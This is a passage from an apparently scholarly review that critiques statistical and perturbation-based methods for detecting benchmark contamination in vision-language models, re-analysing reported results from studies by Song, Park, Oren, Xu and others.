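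About two thirds of the gain (5.9 points) remained after the options were shuffled. If the model had learned only which letter to choose, it would have scored below the clean model, because the memorized letter was now always wrong. It must also have learned something about the content of the answers. In the heart question, option shuffling can detect a model that has memorized "option C", because that answer is wrong once the options move, but it can't detect one that has memorized "chamber R" and still answers correctly without finding the ventricle.

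### Guessing a hidden word in a caption

Image-caption benchmarks have no answer options to shuffle, so Song and colleagues hide one noun, verb or adjective in the caption and ask the model to fill it in. They then translate the caption into Chinese and back into English, hide a word in the new version and ask again. A model that has memorized the original wording should do worse on the rephrased caption.

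Adding 1,000 captioned images from NoCaps, a captioning benchmark, to LLaVA-1.5's tuning data raised its success on the original captions by 5.2 points on average, but by only 1.1 points on the rephrased ones. Memory of a caption apparently depends more on its exact wording than memory of a multiple-choice answer depends on the order of the options.

The two versions may differ in difficulty, which weakens this test. The program picks the hidden word separately in each, so it may hide "bike" in one and "woods" in the other. A machine-translated sentence may also be harder for any model to complete. Even the clean LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.9 points lower on the rephrased captions.

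### An audit of twelve models

Song and colleagues then applied the tests to nine open and three commercial models. They summarize each result with two measures. Delta is the change in accuracy and phi is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before the change but not after it:

Δ = accuracy after the change − accuracy before

Φ = number of answers that went from right to wrong / number of questions.

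Based on experiments with LLaVA-1.5, the study counts a multiple-choice drop of at least 0.2 points as minor leakage, at least 1.6 as partial and at least 2.9 as severe. It concludes that contamination is common, that commercial models are more contaminated and that older benchmarks leak more than newer ones.

They do not test whether the drops could be due to chance, but their two measures are enough to do so. On n questions, Φn answers were lost and (Φ + Δ)n were gained. McNemar's test, which *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses for the same comparison of original and shuffled options, considers only the answers that changed:

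z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained).

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The table applies this to some of the more informative results.

| Model | Questions | Δ | Lost | Gained | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ScienceQA training split (2,000) | −5.3 | 306 | 200 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ScienceQA test split (1,340) | −2.4 | 166 | 134 | 1.9 |
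| idefics2-8b | ScienceQA training split | −1.2 | 74 | 50 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | ScienceQA training split | −0.6 | 132 | 120 | 0.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | ScienceQA training split | −0.3 | 40 | 34 | 0.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | MMStar (1,000) | +3.2 | 51 | 83 | −2.8 |
| Yi-VL-6B | MMStar | +5.2 | 93 | 145 | −3.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop on the training split is too large to be chance. Its drop on the test split, which matters more for the benchmark, is not significant. The difference between the two drops could also be chance, so it is weak evidence that the training split leaked more. The result for idefics2 is borderline, and chance alone would produce about one drop of that size in 36 comparisons (twelve models on three sets of questions).

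The "minor" category mostly captures noise. When as many answers change as they did for Claude on the test split, Δ has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a model with no sensitivity to option order would show a drop of at least 0.2 points about 44% of the time. Retraining adds more variation. The LLaVA-1.5-7B in the audit, presumably the released version, gained 1.3 points when the options moved, whereas the clean copy that Song and colleagues trained gained 0.1.

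The test can also miss real exposure. InternVL2's tuning data includes ScienceQA, according to the overlap analysis in the same paper, yet after shuffling the model got only six fewer questions right out of 2,000 on the training split. It also had the lowest Φ of any model there, at 2.0%. Fuyu-8b, which got only about 37% of the questions right, had a Φ of 13.4%. Φ therefore seems to reflect how inconsistent a model's answers are more than whether it trained on the questions.

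The caption results have a similar problem. Song and colleagues included a recent set of captioned vintage artworks as a contrast to older, more exposed benchmarks. But the two largest drops in the caption audit, 5.7 points for Phi-3-vision and 5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, were on this set. Either the new captions had already leaked or rephrasing made them harder to complete.

### Why option order matters without memory

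On MMStar, nine of the twelve models scored higher after the answer options were shuffled, three of them significantly. Memorisation cannot explain these gains, because a model that had memorised the original order should score lower. The models probably favour certain answer positions, and shuffling happened to move more right answers into those positions. The same bias can lower a score on another benchmark.

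Other studies find large effects from reordering the answer options, but nobody has tied these to contamination. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (Zong, Yu and colleagues, 2023) counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every order. Under this rule, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on ScienceQA fell from 67.8% to 45.6%. In text-only models, moving the right answer to the least favoured position lowered scores much less than requiring a correct answer in every order, so Zong and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of the wrong options matters too.

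In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, Zhang (2026) reversed the order of the answer options for four Qwen models, which changed 5% to 11% of their answers on ScienceQA and 30% to 45% on MMMU. Averaging each model's probabilities over all rotations of the options raised accuracy on both benchmarks for all four models. If the models had mainly been recalling the original order, mixing in unfamiliar orders would probably have lowered accuracy. The improvement is only weak evidence against recall, because averaging also helps any model whose answers are inconsistent.

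Newer models change their answers less often when the options are reordered, but they still change some. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, gave 18 models the same questions with the options in six different orders. The six commercial models changed their answer at least once on 9% to 23% of the questions, and the smallest open model on 79%. Some of these changes are random, since a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. To account for this, Paruchuri and colleagues also sent two Gemini models the original order six times and subtracted the share of answers that changed. Song and colleagues' audit has no such control.

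The effect of shuffling varies widely between models and tasks. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese multimodal benchmark, shuffling lowered accuracy by only 0.33 points. In *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a text benchmark whose questions can have several right answers, Claude 3 Haiku lost 24 points, the most of the three models tested. The paper attributes this to habits that models pick up from training data with a fixed order of options. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a similar weakness, that could also explain its drop on ScienceQA.

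Even the punctuation around the answer options can change a score. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested 48 ways of labelling and separating the options while controlling for their order. One VLM's accuracy on a set of everyday photographs differed by nearly 50 points between two formats. Song and colleagues tested three wordings of their instruction and Δ changed by at most 0.1 points, so the instruction is unlikely to have caused the drops. Their check doesn't cover the formatting that Rosenthal and colleagues varied.

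A more sensitive version of the shuffling test uses probabilities instead of answers. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) calculate the probability that a text-only model assigns to a question with its options in each possible order (24 orders for four options). They flag the question if the original order is the most probable. The method correctly classified 71% of questions as trained on or not after LLaMA2-7B had trained once on 500 MMLU questions, and 91% after ten passes.

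The published rates imply that after one training pass, the method flagged 62% of the trained questions but also about 20% of the untrained ones. Chance would flag one in 24, or 4%. The high rate on untrained questions may be because LLaMA2 had already seen part of MMLU, or because the original answer order is often the natural one, such as numbers from smallest to largest. The method usually can't be used on commercial models, because it needs the probability of the whole question.

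### Tracing leaks to the language backbone

Song and colleagues also examined whether contamination came from the backbones' training text. They gave six backbones 1,000 MMStar questions without the images and told them to reply "I don't know" when unsure. They treated correct answers as a sign that the question text had leaked. LLaMA2-7B, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5, got 25.6% right, and the other five got between 3.4% and 13.2%.

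All these scores are close to or below what guessing among four options would give. But the instruction complicates this comparison, because a reply of "I don't know" counts as wrong. LLaMA2 gave that reply 238 times and got 34% of the remaining 762 questions right. That is better than guessing, though knowledge and shortcuts could explain it as well as memory could. A backbone may also score low only because it declined to answer more often.

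Without the instruction to say "I don't know", LLaMA2 scored 44.8%. Song and colleagues attribute the higher score to lucky guesses. But LLaMA2 got 192 more answers right without the instruction, and guessing would have produced only about 60 right answers on the 238 questions it had declined. Either the instruction also changed many other answers, or LLaMA2 could answer more of the declined questions than luck would explain. The 44.8% is also hard to reconcile with the MMStar team's blind tests, in which no language model scored above 26.4%.

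Song and colleagues cite a link between the backbones' scores and their VLMs' Φ as further evidence. Across the six pairs they list, the correlation is only about 0.4, which could easily arise by chance. Text-only contamination of the backbones is plausible, but this experiment does not establish it.

### Changing the image so that the answer changes

Park and colleagues (ICLR 2026) change the picture but keep the question and options the same. In one example, a photograph shows a road sign with a speed limit of 35, and the options are 25, 35 and 45. They replace the sign with one that reads 45. A model can still answer correctly by reading the sign, but not by recalling the old answer.

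A program makes these changes in four steps:

1. It picks one of the wrong options at random as the new correct answer.
2. GPT-4o receives the question with the old and new answers and writes a detailed description of a picture in which the new answer is true.
3. An image generator, Flux with an add-on called ControlNet, draws the new picture from the description and from an outline of the edges in the original, which preserves the composition.
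4. People discard every picture that does not clearly support exactly one answer.

GPT-4o needed both the original and the new answer. When it received only the question and the new answer, the generator often left out a crucial detail, and clean models did much worse on the results.

Park and colleagues tested the method on MMStar and on RealWorldQA, a set of 765 questions about real-world scenes. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B directly on the test questions for one to three passes. Some runs changed all the model's weights, some changed only part of the model, and others used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They chose learning rates that would raise the test scores.

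The table shows some of the MMStar results. The contaminated Qwen2-VL runs retrained only the language backbone, and the LLaVA-1.5 runs retrained the whole model.

| Model | Trained on | Passes | Original items | Altered items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | No test items | – | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | MMStar | 1 | 80.2 | 50.7 | −29.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | MMStar | 3 | 97.2 | 49.1 | −48.1 |
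| Qwen2-VL | Six benchmarks, including MMStar | 3 | 99.0 | 56.0 | −43.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | No test items | – | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MMStar | 1 | 41.8 | 33.3 | −8.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MMStar | 3 | 50.7 | 37.0 | −13.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Six benchmarks, including MMStar | 1 | 32.2 | 30.4 | −1.8 |

The paper's main comparison reports the drop from 99.0% to 56.0% for training on MMStar alone, but its appendix lists the same figures for the six-benchmark mixture. Either way, contaminated models score lower on the altered items, while clean models score higher because the generator tends to make the decisive detail larger and clearer. The contaminated Qwen2-VL still got about half of the altered items right, although the answer it had trained on was wrong for every one of them, so memorisation did not always override the picture.

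Rewording the questions before training made little difference to the scores. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each MMStar question and trained on the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. After three passes, Qwen2-VL scored 98.0% on the original questions and 54.3% on the altered ones, close to its scores after training on exact copies.

The method also worked with real photographs. NaturalBench, another VLM benchmark, pairs photographs of the same kind of scene under different conditions. A clean LLaVA-1.5 scored about 66% on both halves. After three passes over one half, the fully retrained model scored 98.6% on that half and 52.7% on the other. Artefacts of the image generator therefore cannot be the main reason for the drops.

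### Why older detectors missed contaminated models

Park and colleagues set three requirements for a detector. It should work without a clean copy of the model, detect contamination however the model was trained, and give a stronger signal the more times the model was trained on the test. They then ran several older methods on the same contaminated models.

MMBench introduced CircularEval to reduce the effect of option order. It rotates the options and gives credit only if the model is right in every rotation. Using it to detect contamination assumes that contaminated models lose more points under this rule than clean ones. On MMStar, the clean Qwen2-VL lost 6.1 points. It also lost 6.1 points after two passes of training on test questions, and 6.3 after three. Park and colleagues count the three-pass run as detected, but it differs from the clean model by a single question.

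CircularEval failed here because the contaminated model had learned the content of the answers, so it still got about 92% of the questions right in every rotation. CircularEval worked better on RealWorldQA, where the scores of all the contaminated LLaVA-1.5 models fell more than the clean model's. But evaluators need a clean copy of a model to know how large a drop is suspicious, and outsiders don't have one for a commercial model.

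One MMStar result is also puzzling, because a LLaVA-1.5 model trained with LoRA scored higher under CircularEval (55.6%) than without it (54.3%). CircularEval requires a correct answer for every rotation of the options, so it cannot raise a score if the original order is among the rotations and the model's answers don't vary between runs. At least one of these conditions probably failed.

Choice confusion replaces the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions. Clean models benefit because the new options are easy to rule out, and the clean LLaVA-1.5 gained 34 points on MMStar. All the contaminated LLaVA-1.5 models also gained, by 1 to 21 points, although contaminated models are supposed to score lower than on the original questions. The right answer is still among the options, so a model can recognize it from memory or find it by elimination.

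The multimodal leakage metric from the previous section failed to flag a LLaVA-1.5 model after three passes of training on the test, because the model's score without images had fallen from 19.4% to 8.7%. Evidently, training a model on questions with their images can make it worse at answering without the images. Park and colleagues also rate Song and colleagues' option shuffling as failing all three requirements, but they publish no results for it.

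### When detection and inflation come apart

Park and colleagues classify a model as contaminated if it scores lower on the altered items than on the originals. This rule needs no clean copy, but it assumes that the altered items are no harder. That assumption clearly holds for MMStar. On RealWorldQA, the clean Qwen2-VL scored only 0.9 points higher on the altered items, or four questions out of 440. If a quarter of its answers had changed between the two versions, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, and a clean model with the same true gain would appear contaminated about a third of the time.

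Park and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models. All four did better on the altered RealWorldQA items, and the smallest gain was 0.7 points. This fits the rule but doesn't confirm it, because the researchers had to assume that the four models were uncontaminated.

Some of the drops may come from damage to the model rather than memorisation. After one pass over MMStar, LLaVA-1.5 scored only 4 points higher than the clean model on the original questions but 36 points lower on the altered ones. After one pass over the six-benchmark mixture, it did worse than the clean model even on questions it had just trained on. The detector correctly flagged that model as contaminated, although its benchmark score was not inflated. Training a copy in the same way on similar questions from outside the test would show how much of the drop comes from damage.

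Training on the test can also raise a model's score on altered items. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 500 images from CounterCurate, a set of image pairs, and asked it to describe the pictures in its own words. After one pass of ordinary fine-tuning, its score rose from 72.2% to 87.7%. Its score on the altered counterparts also rose, from 76.9% to between 88% and 89%, so the rule missed the contamination in all three such runs. If training on the test also makes a model better at the task, its score can be inflated even though it still handles the altered items.

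The most realistic experiment gave the weakest signal. Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 tuning items and trained for one pass. The model's score on the original items did not rise (52.1% before and 51.8% after). Its score on the altered items fell from 56.4% to 50.0%, eight questions below its score on the originals. The detector flagged the model, but that gap could easily be chance.

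Song and colleagues had used the same model and a similar dilution, and their ScienceQA score rose by 9.0 points. ScienceQA's repeated questions may explain part of the difference, since what the model learns from one item can help with another, while RealWorldQA's scenes probably have less in common. How much a leak inflates a score therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the amount leaked.

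In most of Park and colleagues' other runs, exposure to test questions was far more concentrated than it would be in an accidental leak. The models trained on little except benchmark questions at the end of their training, with no later data to make them forget. They also had only 7 or 13 billion parameters. The experiments show what heavy, recent exposure does to small models, but they reveal little about what a commercial model retains from a homework page that appeared once in its pretraining data.

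### Why exam questions are harder to alter

Image alteration works only for questions that depend on the image, because changing the picture doesn't change the right answer if a model can answer from the text alone. Park and colleagues therefore chose MMStar and RealWorldQA. The method doesn't work for the many ScienceQA questions that don't need their image.

The method is also limited by its image generator, which had trouble with text and complex geometry, so people had to discard many of its pictures. Of RealWorldQA's 765 items, 440 remained. The paper gives both 478 and 495 as the number left from MMStar's 1,500. The published percentages match 495, which means about two thirds of MMStar goes untested.

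Park and colleagues consider the remaining items representative because clean models score about the same on them as on the full benchmark. This is doubtful for LLaVA-1.5, which scored 37.8% on the remaining items and 32.9% on all of MMStar, implying about 30% on the discarded items. The gap between the remaining and discarded items is unlikely to be chance (z is about 2.8), so the filter probably favoured easier questions.

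Automatic filtering is cheaper than filtering by people, at less than two dollars per 1,000 pictures, but stricter. OpenAI's o3 model accepted 294 of the RealWorldQA pictures, including 253 of the 440 that people had accepted, and rejected the other 187. In this smaller set, the contaminated models still did worse on the altered items, although the drop for Qwen2-VL trained with LoRA shrank to between 2 and 5 points.

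The generator draws most elements of exam figures badly. To alter the heart question, it would have to move the label R to another chamber while keeping all four labels legible and the anatomy correct. A small error could make the question unanswerable or leave the old answer correct. Circuit diagrams, graphs and geometry problems are difficult to alter for the same reason, and in many of them changing one number also requires new answer options. Park and colleagues expect better image generators to reduce the need for filtering. Until then, their results apply mainly to photographs and simple scenes, and less to the exam and textbook figures in benchmarks such as MMMU.

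## Can statistical tests show that a model has seen a benchmark?

Statistical tests leave the images unchanged, so they avoid the difficulty of altering exam figures. Most of them rely on the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training raises the probabilities of the texts in the training data. But a text can also be probable because it is easy to predict, so a test needs a way to distinguish between these two causes.

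### Does the model prefer the published order?

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) looks for signs that a model has memorized the order of a benchmark's questions. That order is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the benchmark file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. A model trained on the file has learned to predict the second question right after the first, so it should assign the published order a higher probability than other orders.

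To run the test, a researcher joins the questions into one long text and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. The researcher then shuffles the questions m times and repeats the calculation. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders at least as probable as the published one) / (m + 1).

If the model has never seen the file, the published order is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 orders. If the published order ranks above all of 99 shuffles, p is 1/100, a result that would occur by chance once in a hundred tests.

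With m shuffles, p can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so strong evidence would require a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into blocks. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from the log probability of the published version. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

They tried both versions on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten known test sets. The tests detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

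The test fails if the published order is not arbitrary, for example if similar questions are grouped together. When Oren and colleagues applied it to MMLU, 14 of the 57 files produced a positive result for GPT-2 or BioMedLM. Neither model could have seen the questions, because GPT-2 is older than MMLU and BioMedLM trained only on medical literature. After excluding these files, Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination in four open models. The lowest p-value for an individual test set was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. With 31 tests, at least one value that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

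The order test has a more basic limit for benchmarks built from exams and textbooks. If the heart question reached the training data through a homework page, it probably followed a different question there than in the benchmark. The model could have seen every question on its original website and still assign the benchmark's order no higher probability than a shuffled one.

### Unusually predictable words

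Min-K%++ tests one item at a time. Its predecessor, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of the least probable tokens in a text, because an unfamiliar text is more likely to contain a few surprising words than a familiar one. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% and used the least probable 20% of tokens.

Min-K%++ also allows for how predictable each position is. For token x_t after the text x_<t, the score, as *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) sets it out, is

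score(x_t) = [log p(x_t | x_<t) − μ] / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over all the tokens the model might choose next, weighted by their probabilities. The final score is the average of the lowest k% of token scores.

Suppose a model is given "Which chamber pumps blood into the" and assigns "aorta" a probability of 0.5, "lungs" 0.3 and "body" 0.2. Using natural logarithms and weighting by these probabilities, the mean log probability μ is −1.03 and the standard deviation σ is 0.36. A token's score is its log probability minus μ, divided by σ, so "aorta" scores 0.92 and "body" scores −1.59. If even the lowest-scoring tokens in a benchmark item have high scores, the model may have trained on that item.

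Researchers usually report the accuracy of such detectors as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. Min-K% averaged 72% in its original paper. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports that Min-K%++ reached 81.5% on computer code with the largest model in its comparison, but only 50% to 55% on articles from PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers.

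High figures sometimes reflect how researchers built the detector's test. According to *Gap-K%* (2026), the widely used WikiMIA dataset uses dates to label Wikipedia texts as seen or unseen. A detector can then do well by identifying texts about recent events.

### An audit of medical VLMs

Xu and colleagues applied both methods to open VLMs, and also searched for similar images and compared the models with one another. They tested InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and CheXagent-8b, which specializes in chest X-rays, on SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD. For a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, they used 4,999 questions from a public copy and added a fifth model, MedGemma-4B.

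The controls are the most valuable part of the audit. Xu and colleagues ran the text tests on BLIP-2, a general VLM from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions, and in some cases on a similar model, InstructBLIP. If a test also flags BLIP-2, something other than contamination probably caused the result.

The image search described earlier does not query the VLMs. It flagged 19.8% of SLAKE images (19 distinct images) under one encoder and 4.2% (4 distinct images) under the other. Nearly all the matches came from different patients. Two of the medical figures were each the closest match for two SLAKE images, which is more typical of lookalikes than of copies.

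The search flagged none of 2,000 paintings or 2,000 everyday photographs, so it doesn't flag images indiscriminately. The stricter encoder flagged 0.9% of VQA-RAD questions.

Xu and colleagues then checked whether the models assigned higher probability to correct answers when the questions were about flagged SLAKE images rather than unflagged ones. The difference in average log probability per token ranged from −0.22 to +0.27 across the four models, and was +0.03 for BLIP-2. They conclude that the overlap gave no measurable advantage. The largest difference, for Qwen2.5-VL, would make each answer token about 1.3 times as probable, which may not be negligible. But the questions about flagged and unflagged images also differ, so the overlap may not be the cause.

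**The order test.** The table shows the p-values, based on 10,000 shuffles.

| Model | SLAKE | PathVQA | VQA-RAD | OmniMedVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.139 | ≤0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0005 | 0.990 | 0.585 | ≤0.0001 |
| CheXagent | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.952 | ≤0.0001 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.443 | 0.0020 | 0.120 | 0.0008 |
| MedGemma | – | – | – | 0.0028 |
| BLIP-2 (control) | 0.31 | 0.0016 | Not significant | 1.000 |
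| InstructBLIP (control) | 0.97 | 1.000 | 0.91 | – |

The test flagged LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA, but it also flagged BLIP-2. Xu and colleagues attribute both results to the order of the questions in the PathVQA release, which are apparently grouped by source slide. Without BLIP-2 as a control, they would have reported a leak, as they did in an earlier draft.

On OmniMedVQA, the order test flagged all five VLMs but not BLIP-2. Xu and colleagues call this their strongest evidence that the test can detect exposure to a medical benchmark, and they advise treating the public copy as contaminated. That copy has only a training split, so developers may have used it openly.

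However, BLIP-2's p-value of 1.000 is a reason for doubt. A clean model should produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A value that rounds to 1.000 means that almost every shuffle scored at least as high as the published order, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tests. BLIP-2 is therefore also sensitive to the order of OmniMedVQA, but in the opposite direction. CheXagent and InstructBLIP show the same reversed pattern on PathVQA. The order of these files evidently affects the statistic even for models that don't score the published order higher than the shuffles.

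The way the p-values are computed may explain this. Xu and colleagues state that they follow the original scoring, but also that anyone can test new shuffles from each question's saved score, without running the model again. In the original test, each shuffle requires a new run because the probability of a question depends on the questions before it. Saved scores can't capture that dependence. They show only how high and low scores are arranged in the file, and any file that groups similar questions may produce a pattern.

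As a further check, they sorted the questions by a code computed from each item's identifier, which effectively randomized their order, and the signals disappeared. They acknowledge that this would happen whether the cause was memorization or grouping, so the control models are needed to tell the two apart.

The remaining result is Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE. Its p-value is 0.0135 after multiplying by 27 to correct for the number of tests, and the test flagged neither control. This result justifies a closer look at Qwen's training data, but the doubts about the statistic apply here too.

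Min-K%++ scores are hard to interpret alone, so Xu and colleagues subtracted the median score of the other models from each model's score on the same question. They flagged a model if the difference exceeded 100 on more than 5% of questions. On SLAKE, the difference exceeded 100 on about 24% of questions for both CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision. The 25 questions with the largest differences were also the same for both models, whereas the expected overlap by chance was 0.6 questions. It looked as if both had trained on the same leaked data.

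When BLIP-2 was added, it was flagged on 19.8% of questions and had the same top 25. The apparent leak came from the comparison group. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 had very low scores on many short-answer questions, which lowered the median and made the other models look suspiciously good. A simulation with no contamination reproduced the effect.

The differences are as large as 3,400, which fits this explanation. Min-K%++ divides by σ, which is close to zero when a model is nearly certain of the next token. If the reference answer uses a different token, perhaps "yes" instead of "Yes", the score can fall to minus several thousand. All the flagged questions had closed answers, such as yes or no.

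These results are evidence against using Min-K%++ to compare a few models. They are weaker evidence against the original method, which doesn't use a group median. They also assume that BLIP-2 wasn't trained on SLAKE, PathVQA or VQA-RAD. All three were online before its release, and the lack of documented training on them doesn't prove that none took place. But BLIP-2 is unlikely to have memorized exactly the same questions as two newer models.

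### Completing a question from its opening

Some tests need only a model's text output. In a completion test, a researcher gives the model the start of an item and checks whether it continues with the original words. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) does this at several points in each item and treats the item as suspect if the model predicts the next five tokens correctly at all of them.

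Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this test to *OlympicArena*, their benchmark of 11,163 problems from 62 academic competitions, of which 4,960 have images. They joined each problem to its solution and also accepted continuations that were at least 75% similar to the original.

| Model tested | Problems flagged | Solved by its text-only chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B | 43 | 14 |
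| InternLM2-20B | 19 | 2 |
| Yi-34B | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen-7B | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | – |

The highest count is only 0.4% of the benchmark. Huang and colleagues conclude that leakage is minimal and that models can't solve most of the leaked problems.

The number of solved problems may be too high. Qwen1.5-32B's chat version is listed as solving 14 flagged problems, and the results for the other subjects imply that nine of these are programming problems. But the same tables list Qwen-7B's chat version as solving its one flagged programming problem, although it solved no programming problems in the main evaluation. Without programming, Qwen1.5-32B's chat version solved 5 of 34 flagged problems (15%), which is below its overall accuracy of 23.7% and so gives no sign that exposure inflated its score.

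The test may also have flagged some problems that the model had not seen. Huang and colleagues print one flagged example, a physics problem about the quantum Hall effect. Two of the five predicted fragments complete the mass and charge of the electron, which a model could know from any physics textbook. The five fragments total about 25 tokens, while an average problem and its solution have about 660.

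The test can miss leaks too. It flagged 12 problems for Yi-34B before chat training and only two afterwards, though that training probably didn't erase what the model had learned. Huang and colleagues could test GPT-4o only as a chat model, so its zero flagged problems are weak evidence that it hadn't seen the benchmark. The test also doesn't use the images, so it can't show whether a model saw a problem together with its figure.

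*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) counts a flagged item as a strong leak only if the model also answers it correctly, because a leaked item does not always inflate a score. Removing every flagged item can raise a model's accuracy if the model did worse on them than on the rest.

### Picking the original wording

*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) asks the model to recognize an item instead of reproducing it. The model has to pick the exact original text from a list that also includes three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and "none of the provided options". For the heart question, the synonyms might turn "pumps" into "sends" or "chamber" into "cavity". The model replies with a single letter, so the quiz works on closed models and avoids filters that stop them from reciting copyrighted text.

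To measure a model's preference for certain option positions, Golchin and Surdeanu first give a quiz in which all four texts are paraphrases. They then place the original in each position that the model chose less often than chance and take the highest score as the maximum contamination. The minimum corrects for lucky choices:

minimum = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which the model picked the original, and p_e is the share on which it had picked the same position when that position held a paraphrase.

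In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) applied the quiz to the text of 286 questions with images from Polish specialist exams held between 2023 and 2026. They describe the contamination as negligible, though the estimates are not all close to zero.

| Model | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bielik-11B | 15.4% | 29.0% |
| LLaVA-PLLuM-12B | 11.2% | 22.4% |
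| Qwen3.6-27B | 10.9% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.1% | 22.0% |

Gemma and Qwen behaved very differently, which the ranges do not show. By the formula above, Gemma chose the same position on about 22% of questions whether or not the original was there, so there is no sign that it recognised the original. Qwen chose that position about once in 286 questions when it held a paraphrase, but 32 times when it held the original, a difference far too large to be chance.

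Qwen may have recognized about 30 questions, which were available on the exam authority's website. But it may instead have picked the originals because their wording sounded more natural than the three versions with substituted words. The first quiz can't test for this because it doesn't include an original. A better control would be exam questions written after the models' training cutoffs. If Qwen picked the original just as often on those questions, it would be responding to style.

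The quiz also has weaknesses that could hide contamination. It normally names the dataset, which may help a model recall it, but Pokrywka and colleagues warn that their new benchmark has no established name. They also tested only one model from each family. The OpenAI model was GPT-5.4-nano, so the result is weak evidence about contamination in GPT-5.6, the only model that outscored the human candidates.

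### A trained detector and its controls

*FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2026) trains a neural network to detect contamination. For each item, a program makes 24 altered versions of the text by replacing, removing, repeating or swapping words, and leaves the image unchanged. A VLM's loss is higher when it assigns a text a lower probability. If the VLM has trained on an item, its loss should rise more sharply when the wording changes than for an unseen item.

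Emelyanov and colleagues computed these differences for a clean VLM and for a copy they had fine-tuned on the items. They trained the detector to distinguish the two using the changes in loss and in the meaning of the text. Its AUC averaged 88.7% across pairs of image models. It was 96% to 99.7% when the detector was tested on the model it had been trained with, but only 65.8% when it was trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and tested on Gemma-3-4B. The results for unfamiliar models matter more to an outside auditor, who usually has no contaminated copy of the model under investigation.

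Emelyanov and colleagues also checked earlier research by training simple classifiers to separate seen from unseen items using only features of the items, without querying any VLM. If the two groups were alike, the classifiers would score about 50%. On three image datasets for testing detectors, the classifiers scored 98.6% to 99.9%, while the best published detectors had scored 74% to 94%. The detectors may have been recognizing differences between the groups, such as photographs versus generated images, instead of signs of training. To avoid this problem in their own experiments, Emelyanov and colleagues used random splits of a Russian benchmark.

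They also compared FiMMIA with Song and colleagues' shuffling and caption tests on English benchmarks, and report almost complete agreement. But in their published figures, the methods agree in only seven of twelve cases if we count a leak whenever FiMMIA flags more than 10% of items, or, for Song and colleagues' tests, whenever there is any drop. Even complete agreement would not have proved much, because many of those drops could be due to chance.

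FiMMIA's experiments cover only fine-tuning with LoRA, and Emelyanov and colleagues caution that results for pretraining may differ.

### What the tests need and what they can miss

Closed models often return only text, or probabilities for a few of the likeliest tokens. This rules out several of the tests.

| Test | What the tester needs | What else can cause a positive result | What it can easily miss |
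|---|---|---|---|
| Order test | Probability of the whole text in any order | Similar questions grouped together | Items from their original web pages |
| Min-K%++ | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | Easy text, or a poor comparison group | Items seen only a few times |
| Text completion | Written continuations | Standard phrases and well-known facts | Leaks in models trained to chat |
| Contamination quiz | One letter per question | Unnatural paraphrases | Reworded or translated items |
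| Image search | The training images, or a substitute collection | Lookalikes | Sources outside the collection |
| FiMMIA | Loss for each item | Differences between model families | Possibly anything learned in pretraining |

None of the text tests directly measures whether a model has seen an image. Typical vision-language models predict text, not images, so they don't assign a probability to the image itself. A tester can only check whether the image makes the question or answer more probable, and it would do that for any model that understands the image, even one that hadn't seen it in training.

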